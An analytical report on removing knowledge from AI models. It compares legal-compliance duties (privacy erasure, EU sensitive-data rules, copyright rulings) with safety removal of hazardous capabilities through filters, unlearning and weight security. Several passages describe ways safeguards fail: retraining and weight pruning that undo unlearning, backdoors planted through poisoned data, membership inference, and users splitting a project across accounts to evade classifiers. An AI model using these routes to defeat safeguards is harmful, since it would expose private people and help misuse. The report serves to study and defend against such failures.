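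The CNIL also prefers general rules to a blacklist of people who have complained. A general rule might detect and replace any private person's phone number in an answer, which would also protect people who never made a request. A blacklist can reveal whom it protects, as happened with ChatGPT's blocked names in 2024. If a provider uses a blacklist, it should keep the list secure and assess whether the filter makes the people on it easier to identify.

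### Duties when others hold a copy

A developer that supplies its model to others must also give them an updated version after retraining and, if necessary, require them by contract to use only a regularly updated one. CNIL also wants the developer to encourage recipients of earlier versions to delete or replace them. If the developer relies on filters instead, it must ensure that either it or the users put them in place, depending on how the users run the model. It should also give a company that deploys the model the means to apply the filters.

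These duties suit licensed copies because the developer knows its customers and can require the filter and the updates in their contracts. After an open release, users can leave the filter out, so the filter can't meet a standard that requires it to be impossible to circumvent.

In July 2025, CNIL (2025) announced further recommendations on how companies building on the same model share responsibility, including a study of open source. The January 2026 text still described the guidance on sharing responsibility as forthcoming.

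Just finding the affected copies can be difficult. Developers often fine-tune an open model and publish the result, which others then fine-tune again. CNIL's *Open source AI project* studies these family trees on the Hugging Face platform, partly to prepare for people who want to know which models might contain their data. The owner of the phone number could use such a map to find out whom to contact, but it would not cover copies that people never republished.

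### Sensitive data in the Digital Omnibus

Article 9 of the GDPR bans processing special categories of data, which include data about health, religion, political opinions and sexual orientation, unless a specific exception applies. A developer that collects billions of web pages will almost inevitably collect some of this data, and ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* notes that a strict reading of the ban would make large-scale AI training permanently unlawful.

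In November 2025, the European Commission proposed an exception as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. To qualify under the new Article 9(5), a developer would first have to take measures to avoid collecting sensitive data. If it still found some in its training data or in the model, it would have to remove it. If removal required disproportionate effort, it would instead have to protect the data effectively from being used to produce outputs and from reaching third parties.

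The first two steps regulate holding the data. The third lets the developer keep the data and regulates its disclosure, so it would write into law something close to the fallback the CNIL recommends. A person's HIV diagnosis is sensitive data in this sense, but an ordinary phone number is not. The exception would lift the ban on processing the diagnosis but not repeal the right to erasure, so the person could presumably still ask for the diagnosis to be removed.

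For a closed API, filters can do what the third step describes. The provider keeps the weights and blocks the diagnosis from appearing in answers. If the provider also offers fine-tuning, the filter has to work on customers' fine-tuned models too.

### Whether open weights could satisfy the last condition

Publishing a model's weights gives third parties everything the weights contain. If a developer publishes a model knowing that someone's diagnosis can be recovered from it, it is hard to see how the developer has protected the diagnosis from third parties. Including a filter in the download doesn't change this, and neither does a licence that forbids people to look for the data, because they already have it.

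The developer could try unlearning before the release. If the diagnosis could then not be recovered by any reasonably likely means, the release could comply, but only because the developer had in effect completed the second step and removed the data. If training could bring the diagnosis back, the developer would have to argue that data is still effectively protected when recovering it takes some work. That argument would be weak for most current unlearning methods, because retraining has often restored facts learned in pretraining.

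A developer might also publish a model without knowing that it contains the diagnosis. The duty to remove sensitive data applies once the developer identifies it, so the release could be lawful at first. If the person complains a month later, the developer can no longer protect the data in copies that others hold. Developers who plan an open release therefore have a strong reason to search for sensitive data beforehand. But because the duty applies only to data they have identified, some might be tempted not to look very hard.

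Whether the developer can give a customer a licensed copy of the weights depends on the customer's role. Under the GDPR, a company that processes data only on the developer's behalf is not a third party, so the developer could let a cloud company host the weights. A bank that runs the model on its own servers for its own purposes is a third party, and giving it the weights would raise the same problem as an open release, on a smaller scale. Encrypting the weights might solve this if the bank could not break the encryption.

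### The Council's version and what happens next

EU member states agreed on their position in the Council on October 21, 2026. *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes a narrower exception for sensitive data. Training data may contain such data only incidentally and as a residue, and the developer may not collect it deliberately. A company that finds sensitive data must delete it or, if that is technically impossible, keep it out of outputs and away from third parties.

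In Cornelißen's account, the fallback applies when deletion is technically impossible, a stricter condition than the Commission's "disproportionate effort". An earlier draft by Cyprus, which held the Council presidency in the first half of 2026, covered both. According to Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR*, the draft gave re-engineering the model as an example of disproportionate effort. If that example became law, a developer could argue that it never has to retrain a finished model, and filters would become the normal response. If only technical impossibility counted, a developer that still had its training data would find it hard to justify a filter, because it could retrain without the personal data, however expensive that was.

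The Cypriot draft also excluded data that users type into prompts, so a company could not have used the exception to train on the symptoms people describe to its chatbot. Where erasure was impossible or too difficult, the draft required protection against any further processing, which sounds broader than keeping the data out of answers. Taken literally, that requirement is hard to reconcile with running the model at all, because every answer uses the weights.

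Critics object to the proposal for different reasons. In comments published by the Council of the EU, Latvia argued that an exception for one technology undermines the GDPR's principle of treating technologies alike. The privacy group noyb has focused on a different clause, Article 88bis, which would expressly allow companies to use personal data for AI on the basis of legitimate interest. The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* reports that noyb's founder, Max Schrems, called this a "digital expropriation" of Europeans. Critics also argue that the safeguards the Council added to that clause repeat existing duties. Cornelißen considers the clause less drastic because companies would still have to weigh their interests against those of the people affected.

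From the opposite side, Barczentewicz (2026), in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*, criticized an earlier Council draft for moving too much into explanatory recitals and leaving regulators to interpret them. That criticism applies fairly strongly to "disproportionate effort" and "effectively protect". If the law doesn't specify how much retraining a company must pay for or how often a filter may fail, regulators and courts will have to decide.

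Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position, as Rudl reported in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026). At least in Germany's case, the reported complaints were about trade secrets, cookie rules and the lack of an impact assessment, so the vote is weak evidence of how much support the sensitive-data clause has.

None of this is law yet. Members of the European Parliament have proposed more than 1,000 amendments to the GDPR changes, according to the campaign site GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*. Parliament is expected to settle its position in February 2027. It will then negotiate the final text with the Council and the Commission, and any part of the clause could still change. Until a new law takes effect, developers have to comply with the existing Article 9.

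### Copyright claims about outputs

Copyright law also separates holding from disclosing, though in different terms. A copyright owner can claim that a model's answer copies a protected work, or that the weights contain a copy. The owner can also bring a claim over the copies a developer made to assemble its training data, and no later change to the model can undo that copying.

Filters most directly address copyright claims about a model's outputs. In *Concord v Anthropic*, music publishers sued Anthropic in the United States because Claude reproduced song lyrics. In January 2025, the judge approved an agreement under which Anthropic would keep its existing guardrails against this, apply them to new models, and investigate any failures the publishers reported. The agreement resolved part of the publishers' request for a preliminary injunction and left open whether Anthropic had infringed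 copyright.

The publishers also asked the judge to stop Anthropic from training future models on their lyrics while the case continued. The judge refused in March 2025 because the publishers had not shown that the training would cause them irreparable harm. The guardrails settled the immediate dispute about what users could see, but they did not resolve the claim about training, which continued.

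Something similar happened in London in *Getty Images v Stability AI*. Getty, which licenses photographs, alleged that the image generator Stable Diffusion could produce copies of its pictures. Getty dropped this claim during the trial, after Stability had blocked the prompts in question. It also dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that training took place in the United Kingdom.

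Blocking the prompts resolved the claim only for Stability's own service. Stability had published weights for versions of Stable Diffusion, and people who downloaded them could still enter any prompt, so the block did not protect copyright owners against those users.

Copyright infringement is hard to filter, even on a closed service. A filter can search for an exact passage of a song, but a court may also find infringement in a text that is only substantially similar. The provider might need a filter even after perfect unlearning, because a model can produce a substantially similar work without having trained on the copyright owner's copies, as in Bogen and colleagues' Mickey Mouse example.

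### Claims that the weights contain a copy

The London court did rule on whether the model itself was unlawful. British law forbids importing or dealing in infringing copies, and Getty argued that Stable Diffusion was one because training it in the United Kingdom would have infringed copyright. On November 4, 2025, Mrs Justice Joanna Smith agreed that an intangible article such as a model could be an infringing copy, but held that Stable Diffusion was not one, because it did not store or reproduce Getty's works and had never done so. In December 2025, she gave Getty permission to appeal on this point.

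A week after the London judgment, a court in Munich reached the opposite conclusion about a language model. GEMA, which manages rights for German songwriters and music publishers, had sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known songs. ChatGPT reproduced much of the lyrics in response to simple prompts. OpenAI argued that its models do not store particular training data, and that users are responsible for the output their prompts produce.

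The Munich Regional Court rejected both arguments on November 11, 2025. It found that the match between the lyrics and the answers was too close to be a coincidence, and that the lyrics were reproducibly fixed in the model's parameters. This made the model itself a reproduction under copyright law, regardless of how the lyrics were stored. The court also held that the German exception for text and data mining did not apply, because the memorisation went beyond analysing the texts and affected the owners' ability to exploit their works. It held that the answers were further infringements and that OpenAI was responsible for them. The judgment was open to appeal.

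The two rulings conflict less than they seem to. The British claim didn't depend on showing that Stable Diffusion had memorised particular photographs, and the judge proceeded on the basis that the model contained no copies. The Munich court, which applied different law, had evidence that the models could reproduce particular lyrics. Both courts could be right about the models they considered, and a British court might decide differently about a model that could reproduce an entire novel.

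In 2025, A. Feder Cooper and colleagues found that Meta's open model Llama 3.1 70B had memorised nearly all of the first Harry Potter book. Cooper and the law professor James Grimmelmann had already argued, in *The Files Are in the Computer*, that a model that has memorised a work contains a copy of it under copyright law. In their view, this is true even if extracting the work requires a suitable prompt, just as a film on a disc is a copy even though nobody can watch it without a player.

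If that is right, a filter leaves the infringing copy in the model's weights. To comply with the Munich ruling on memorisation, OpenAI would need either a licence or weights from which the lyrics could no longer be reproduced. However, a filter would make the claim harder to prove, because it would block answers like those GEMA used to show what was in ChatGPT's model. If the filter were perfect, a copyright owner would need a court to order access to the model behind it. If the weights were open, anyone could test the model without the filter.

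Under American copyright law, an output filter can also help to make it lawful for a model to retain copies of the works it was trained on. In *Bartz v Anthropic*, authors sued over the use of their books to train Claude. In June 2025, Judge William Alsup assumed, for the purpose of his ruling, that the models had retained compressed copies of the books. He still held that training on the books was fair use, an exception that depends partly on the effect on the market for the original work. The authors did not claim that infringing text had reached users, and the judge noted that Anthropic had put software between the model and its users to prevent this.

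That reasoning comes from one trial court and would be less helpful to a developer that publishes its weights. If the weights contain copies of the books, each download may distribute them, and the developer controls no software between the model and its users.

The table sums up what a filter would do for each claim. A filter can prevent future disclosures, but it does not cancel damages for past ones.

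| Case | Claim | Result | Would a filter answer it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Concord v Anthropic* | Claude's answers copy lyrics | Anthropic agreed to keep its guardrails | Yes, for future answers |
| *Concord v Anthropic* | Anthropic trained on lyrics | Judge refused an early ban | No |
| *Getty v Stability AI* | Generated images copy photographs | Getty dropped the claim after Stability blocked the prompts | Yes, on Stability's own service |
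| *Getty v Stability AI* | The model is an infringing copy | Rejected, with permission to appeal | No, but none was needed under this ruling |
| *GEMA v OpenAI* | ChatGPT's answers copy lyrics | Upheld | Yes, for future answers |
| *GEMA v OpenAI* | The weights contain the lyrics | Upheld, open to appeal | No |
| *Bartz v Anthropic* | Training copied books, and the model kept them | Training was fair use | It helped the defence |

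EU policy on AI models has also concentrated on outputs. The copyright chapter of the Commission's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, commits companies that sign it to technical safeguards against infringing outputs. It also asks them to prohibit infringing uses in their terms. For open-source models, which may have no such terms, they have to alert users to the prohibition in the documentation. This notice may deter a company that wants to stay within the law, but it doesn't prevent a user from generating the lyrics. Signing the code also doesn't protect a developer against a claim like GEMA's, because a court can still find that the weights contain a copy.

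## How legal compliance and safety set different tests

Compliance-driven removal means removing or suppressing knowledge to meet a legal duty, such as a duty to suppress a private address. Safety-driven removal means doing so to stop a model from helping someone cause serious harm, for example by giving instructions for producing a pathogen. A provider can use the same filter or unlearning algorithm for both, but a safeguard that satisfies a regulator may do little to stop someone who wants to build a weapon.

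| | Compliance-driven removal | Safety-driven removal |
|---|---|---|
| Who starts it | A person, copyright owner, regulator or court | Usually the developer |
| Target | Records that someone can usually identify | A capability, whatever data it came from |
| Likely attacker | A curious user, or a claimant collecting evidence | Someone who hides their purpose and adapts to the safeguard |
| Cost of one failure | Usually limited to one person or work | Small for a fragment, possibly catastrophic for reliable help |
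| Effort owed | Reasonable or proportionate | Enough to make the risk acceptable, or no release |
| Evidence | Deletion records and tests of outputs | Attacks on the whole system by skilled testers |
| Same knowledge in other models | Rarely an excuse | Reduces the harm this model adds |

### Who asks, and for what

McKinney and colleagues designed their unlearning method for a developer that decides on its own to make a model forget something and can stop when more forgetting would damage the model too much. They contrast this with the older setting for unlearning, in which people withdraw their data and the developer can't refuse just because the model would become less useful. The law is often more lenient, as the French guidance on disproportionate retraining shows.

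Someone who makes a legal request can usually specify what to remove. A person who wants their address erased can state the address, and the developer can search the training data for it. But the limits of a request can still be unclear. Bogen and colleagues ask whether a request to delete images of a person should also cover family photos and pictures with the person in the background. A model may also infer someone's health from details in the prompt and from what it learned about similar people, even if it never trained on that person's medical records. Deleting records can't prevent this, but a filter that blocks health claims about private individuals might.

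The exact wording of an answer matters much more in copyright than elsewhere. Shankar and colleagues describe a "squeezing effect" in negative preference optimisation, an unlearning method that treats the forget set as bad answers. A model's probabilities must add up to one, so making the original text less likely makes other texts more likely, including paraphrases of the original. This can be progress for song lyrics, because copyright protects the expression of an idea and not the idea itself, although a close paraphrase may still infringe. But rewording an address doesn't hide the location, and reworded laboratory instructions are just as useful. Copyright studies often measure how many words an answer shares with the original, so their results are very weak evidence of privacy or safety.

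The attackers also have different aims. In a copyright dispute, the person probing the model is often the copyright owner, who wants to show that it reproduces a work. One clear example may be enough, and the owner has no reason to hide the probing. Someone trying to build a weapon has to collect many answers without attracting attention. A court might also give the copyright owner access to the weights, so keeping a model behind an API doesn't guarantee that a legal opponent can only send queries.

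### Costs and evidence

The total harm from compliance failures tends to grow in proportion to their number, although a single failure can be serious. A leaked address usually harms one person, but it could be fatal for someone hiding from a violent former partner. Harm from safety failures is much more uneven, because most do nothing and a very few could be disastrous. A thousand leaks that each cause \$1,000 of harm cost \$1 million, which is also the expected cost of a single safety failure with a one-in-a-million chance of causing a \$1 trillion disaster. The provider can learn from complaints about the leaks, but it may see no sign of the safety risk until the disaster happens.

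This affects how much a clean test record is worth. If $n$ independent trials produce no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about

$$\frac{3}{n}.$$

A provider therefore needs about 3,000 trials without a leak, a practical number, to show that a filter leaks an address in fewer than one in 1,000 attempts. Showing a rate below one in a million would take about 3 million such trials. Even that would not establish safety against a determined attacker, who picks the questions most likely to work instead of drawing them at random. Safety testing depends more on the testers' skill than on the number of queries for this reason.

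For compliance, a developer can rely partly on records. If the developer deletes a person's data and retrains the model from scratch, the deletion log and training record are good evidence that the data did not influence the new weights, provided the search found every copy. The same records would not show that the model is safe, because the model may infer dangerous information from harmless documents.

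Retraining is weaker evidence when the dispute is about copying. Suppose an artist complains that a generated image resembles their work, and the company retrains the model without that work and gets a similar image. According to Bogen and colleagues, this doesn't show that the company never copied the artist, because copies or derivative works may remain in the training data. A dissimilar image would also be inconclusive, since two models trained on identical data can produce different images.

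Bogen and colleagues expect courts and regulators to focus on whether the developer took reasonable steps, and suggest that a company that did so might avoid very large fines even if some outputs still resembled the removed data. For safety, however, a reasonable attempt that fails is still dangerous. A developer that can't reduce the risk enough can keep the model private instead.

A provider can't normally excuse a leaked address by pointing out that another chatbot reveals it too. Bogen and colleagues note that some privacy laws make exceptions for information that is already public, but whether an exception applies depends on the law, not on what competing models reveal. For safety, what other models already reveal is central because it affects how much harm the new model adds. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy for severe risks, has a section on marginal risk for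 this reason.

### The depth that each threat requires

The July 2026 survey by Shankar and colleagues proposes a minimum standard of unlearning for each threat. It defines three levels:

- **Behavioural suppression:** the model no longer produces the unwanted content under ordinary prompts.
- **Representation-level attenuation:** the content has less influence on the model's internal activity, but an attacker may still recover some of it.
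- **True forgetting:** the model is equivalent, internally and in its answers, to one trained from scratch without the data.

| Threat | Access the attacker needs | Minimum level |
|---|---|---|
| Copyrighted text | Queries | Behavioural suppression |
| Memorised personal data | Gray-box, including membership inference and relearning | Representation-level attenuation |
| False statements the model makes up | Ordinary use | Representation-level attenuation |
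| Hazardous knowledge | From queries to full access | True forgetting |
| Backdoors | Knowledge of the hidden trigger | True forgetting |

Under this scheme, developers have no adequate unlearning defence against the two most serious threats, because no method in the survey reliably achieves true forgetting. The table usefully sets different standards for different threats, but most of its rows depend on assumptions about access that don't always hold.

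Behavioural suppression is enough for copyrighted text if the owner complains only about what users see, but not if the owner claims that the weights hold a copy, as GEMA did successfully in Munich. Even then, requiring true forgetting would be too strict. The Munich court objected to lyrics that the model could reproduce, so a model that retained the song's subject but not its words should be acceptable under that ruling.

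The row for personal data has a different problem, because an address is short and an attacker either gets it or doesn't, whereas part of a chemistry course may be of little use. If a brief training run brings the address back, weakening its representation doesn't protect anyone from an attacker who can do that training. The French test of reasonably likely means is a more suitable standard. On a closed API without fine-tuning, a good filter might meet it without changing the model's representations.

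Membership inference is harder to filter. An attacker tries to determine whether a particular record was in the training data, often from how confidently the model predicts the record's text. If the data came from an HIV clinic, learning that a person's record was included reveals their diagnosis, even if the model never states it. An output filter that checks only the text won't prevent this attack if the API also returns confidence scores. The provider would have to withhold the scores or remove the record's influence on the model.

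For hazardous knowledge, the survey relies on evidence from attackers with full access, citing experiments by Łucki and colleagues. They removed certain directions from an unlearned model's internal activity without changing its weights. This raised accuracy on WMDP's biology questions to 64.7%, compared with 64.4% before unlearning. Across the methods they tested, 0.9% to 2.4% of the weights accounted for the whole effect of unlearning, and pruning those weights restored at least 10 percentage points of accuracy.

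These results are strong evidence against relying on unlearning after a model is stolen or openly released. But someone who can only send queries can't edit the model's internal activity or prune its weights. Behind a closed API, filters have withstood thousands of hours of paid attacks on hazardous topics with few serious failures, even though the knowledge remains in the model. If true forgetting were always required, that protection would count as meaningless, which is hard to accept. The survey's discussion states the requirement more carefully than its table does, applying it to settings where attackers may have access to the model.

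A model could also meet the survey's definition of true forgetting and remain dangerous, because it might derive the missing information from ordinary biology.

The survey's strict standard is easier to defend for backdoors, which attackers create by planting documents in the training data so that a secret phrase makes the model misbehave. The provider can't write an input filter for a phrase it doesn't know, and an output filter may catch an obviously harmful answer but miss a subtle flaw in code. The standard is harder to defend for made-up statements. Shankar and colleagues acknowledge that unlearning suits these poorly because no training document contains the falsehood, whereas a filter can block a known false claim about a named person.

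### The boundary of dual-use knowledge

Bogen and colleagues argue that for dual-use knowledge, which has both beneficial and harmful uses, there is no clear line between what to remove and what to keep. A developer can leave out material that is easy to classify, such as the molecular structure of the smallpox virus. But removing formulas for toxic molecules would still leave the means to derive them, because someone could do so from a high-school chemistry curriculum. Removing the whole curriculum would badly damage the model.

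The danger also depends on what the user already knows. Bogen and colleagues imagine a user who has found a recipe for a toxic molecule elsewhere and asks the model to explain the difficult parts. The model might supply only one missing detail about a reaction, which would be harmless in a chemistry class. Inspecting the weights could not show whether that detail is dangerous, because the danger depends on the rest of the recipe and the user's intent.

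The best reply in favour of filters is that they can account for some of this context. A filter can block an explanation when the prompt contains the recipe, but allow the same explanation in a conversation about homework. The provider can also relax the filter for vetted users, whereas a fact removed from the weights is missing for everyone, including the student doing homework.

Filters also let a provider set different limits for different models. Anthropic (2026) gives an example on its Transparency Hub, a website that summarizes model tests. Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, has expanded safeguards that restrict access to biology research capabilities with both good and harmful uses. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 have narrower safeguards because Anthropic judged them less capable of helping to develop new weapons. Sonnet may therefore answer some harmless biology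 questions that Opus does not.

This reply is persuasive for closed models, but it doesn't solve the boundary problem. Someone still has to write the rules, and a filter has access to only part of the context. A user can lie about their purpose or spread a project over several accounts, and the provider can't control what people do with a harmless answer. Filters do make mistakes about the boundary easier to correct, which is a large advantage when nobody knows exactly where it should be. For the few items with no ordinary use, removal avoids the risk that a filter will fail to block them, and the loss to honest users is small.

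### How developers combine filters and security

Anthropic's treatment of Opus 5.5 shows what a developer currently accepts as sufficient protection. Anthropic assumes that the model can significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, a level it calls CB-1. Experts who tested whether the model could help create new weapons found that it struggled to generate original ideas and made scientific errors that less expert users missed. Anthropic therefore concluded that the model had not reached the higher threshold for new weapons.

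Anthropic released the model with what it calls ASL-3 protections, which combine a deployment standard with a security standard. Its plan for the deployment standard uses classifiers that block harmful exchanges in real time and more powerful ones that look for jailbreaks offline. Neither kind of classifier removes the knowledge from the weights, so they protect the public only while the security standard keeps the weights from being stolen. Anthropic also treats Claude Mythos 5.1 as CB-1, and states that the model's remaining catastrophic risk from chemical and biological weapons is "low but not negligible".

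OpenAI's framework has a similar structure. An appendix lists safeguards against malicious users separately from security controls and also covers safeguards against a misaligned model. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, a model with "High" capability needs safeguards before deployment, and one with "Critical" capability needs them during development. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026, calls this approach defence in depth and lists alignment training, isolated test environments, blocking safeguards and monitoring.

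These requirements may change. Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that OpenAI was rewriting the framework after its Astra model came close to a critical cyber threshold. The company's new monitoring added about 20% in computing overhead, so suppression can require substantial extra computing when a provider has to monitor everything a model does.

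It is also unclear how good the safeguards have to be. The blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* says the framework doesn't specify what level of assurance would be enough to prevent misuse. The framework also doesn't specify whether the High threshold for biology means enabling 0.01% of novices to create a threat or all of them. If a million novices had access, that would be the difference between 100 people and a million.

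According to the same post, misuse through an API is relatively low-stakes because small incidents will probably come before large ones, so the company can withdraw the model before a large one happens. This is a good argument for most cybercrime, which leaves many victims and traces. It is weaker for biological weapons, because the first successful attack could be large and withdrawing the model would not take back instructions it had already given.

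The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI has a safety and security chapter for the most capable models, separate from its copyright chapter. Companies that sign it commit to safety measures that can withstand attacks such as jailbreaks and fine-tuning, taking into account how they release the model. The code lists filtering training data and filtering inputs and outputs as examples, so it doesn't require every developer to remove hazardous knowledge from the weights. Security is covered by a separate commitment. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), published in May, explains how the company's practices align with the code and with California's law on frontier AI. The risks it covers include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones.

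### One closed model, two requests

Suppose a provider in the European Union runs a closed chatbot with input and output filters. During pretraining, the model memorised a woman's home address and learned enough biology to help someone produce a dangerous virus. Customers can't fine-tune it, and no earlier version is available.

The woman asks the provider to erase her address because a former partner is looking for her. The provider confirms that the model can produce the address and finds no good reason to keep it. Retraining immediately would be disproportionately expensive, so the provider deletes the address from the training data for its next model and installs a filter within the one-month deadline for responding. The filter blocks private individuals' home addresses for all users, because the provider can't tell whether a courier or the former partner is asking.

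The provider then tests the filter with indirect questions, other languages and requests to spell the address out. If testers can't get the address by any means someone like the former partner would be reasonably likely to use, the filter is probably enough until the next training run. If any prompt succeeds, the provider should fix the filter and warn her immediately.

On the same day, another user asks how to fix a failed step in growing the virus. Nobody has made a legal request, and no individual has a right to have this knowledge removed. The classifier checks the question together with the earlier conversation and blocks the question. The provider reviews the account and finds a series of harmless-looking questions that fit the same project, so it closes the account. If a vetted vaccine researcher had sent the question, the provider might have allowed an answer.

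To judge this safeguard, the provider needs skilled testers who try to get reliable help with the whole project. A single leaked detail would matter less than a leaked address, as long as the user couldn't get the remaining steps. The filter may be enough if the testers fail, the provider monitors accounts and the weights are secure. But the provider still accepts a small chance of a disaster, and complying with data protection law doesn't reduce it.

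### The same model with published weights

Now suppose the provider plans to publish the weights, which would make its filters and account monitoring useless against anyone who downloads them.

The former partner could download the model and ask for the address. Unlearning might not stop him, since he has a strong motive to try the retraining attacks described earlier. The safest course is to delay publication until the next training run, which will exclude the address. The developer should also look for partial records. If another document names her street and the street has 200 houses, a model that can output the street name has a one-in-200 chance of guessing the right house. He could also search the street himself.

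Releasing the weights adds little danger from the virus if other open models already give equally good help with it. If they don't, the developer needs to leave the hazardous material out of training, show that unlearning withstands retraining, or keep the weights closed.

| | Closed model with filters | Published weights |
|---|---|---|
| Home address | Probably enough until the next training run, if the filter withstands likely attacks | Not enough, so retrain without the address first |
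| Help with the virus | Possibly enough, if skilled testers fail and the weights are secure | Not enough if the model adds to what other open models offer |

After publication, the two tests can give opposite results. If other open models already offered the same help with the virus, the release might add almost no danger and still violate the woman's rights, because what other models know about viruses doesn't justify publishing her address. If the developer had removed every private address but kept a capability that no other open model had, the release could comply with data protection law and still help someone start an epidemic.
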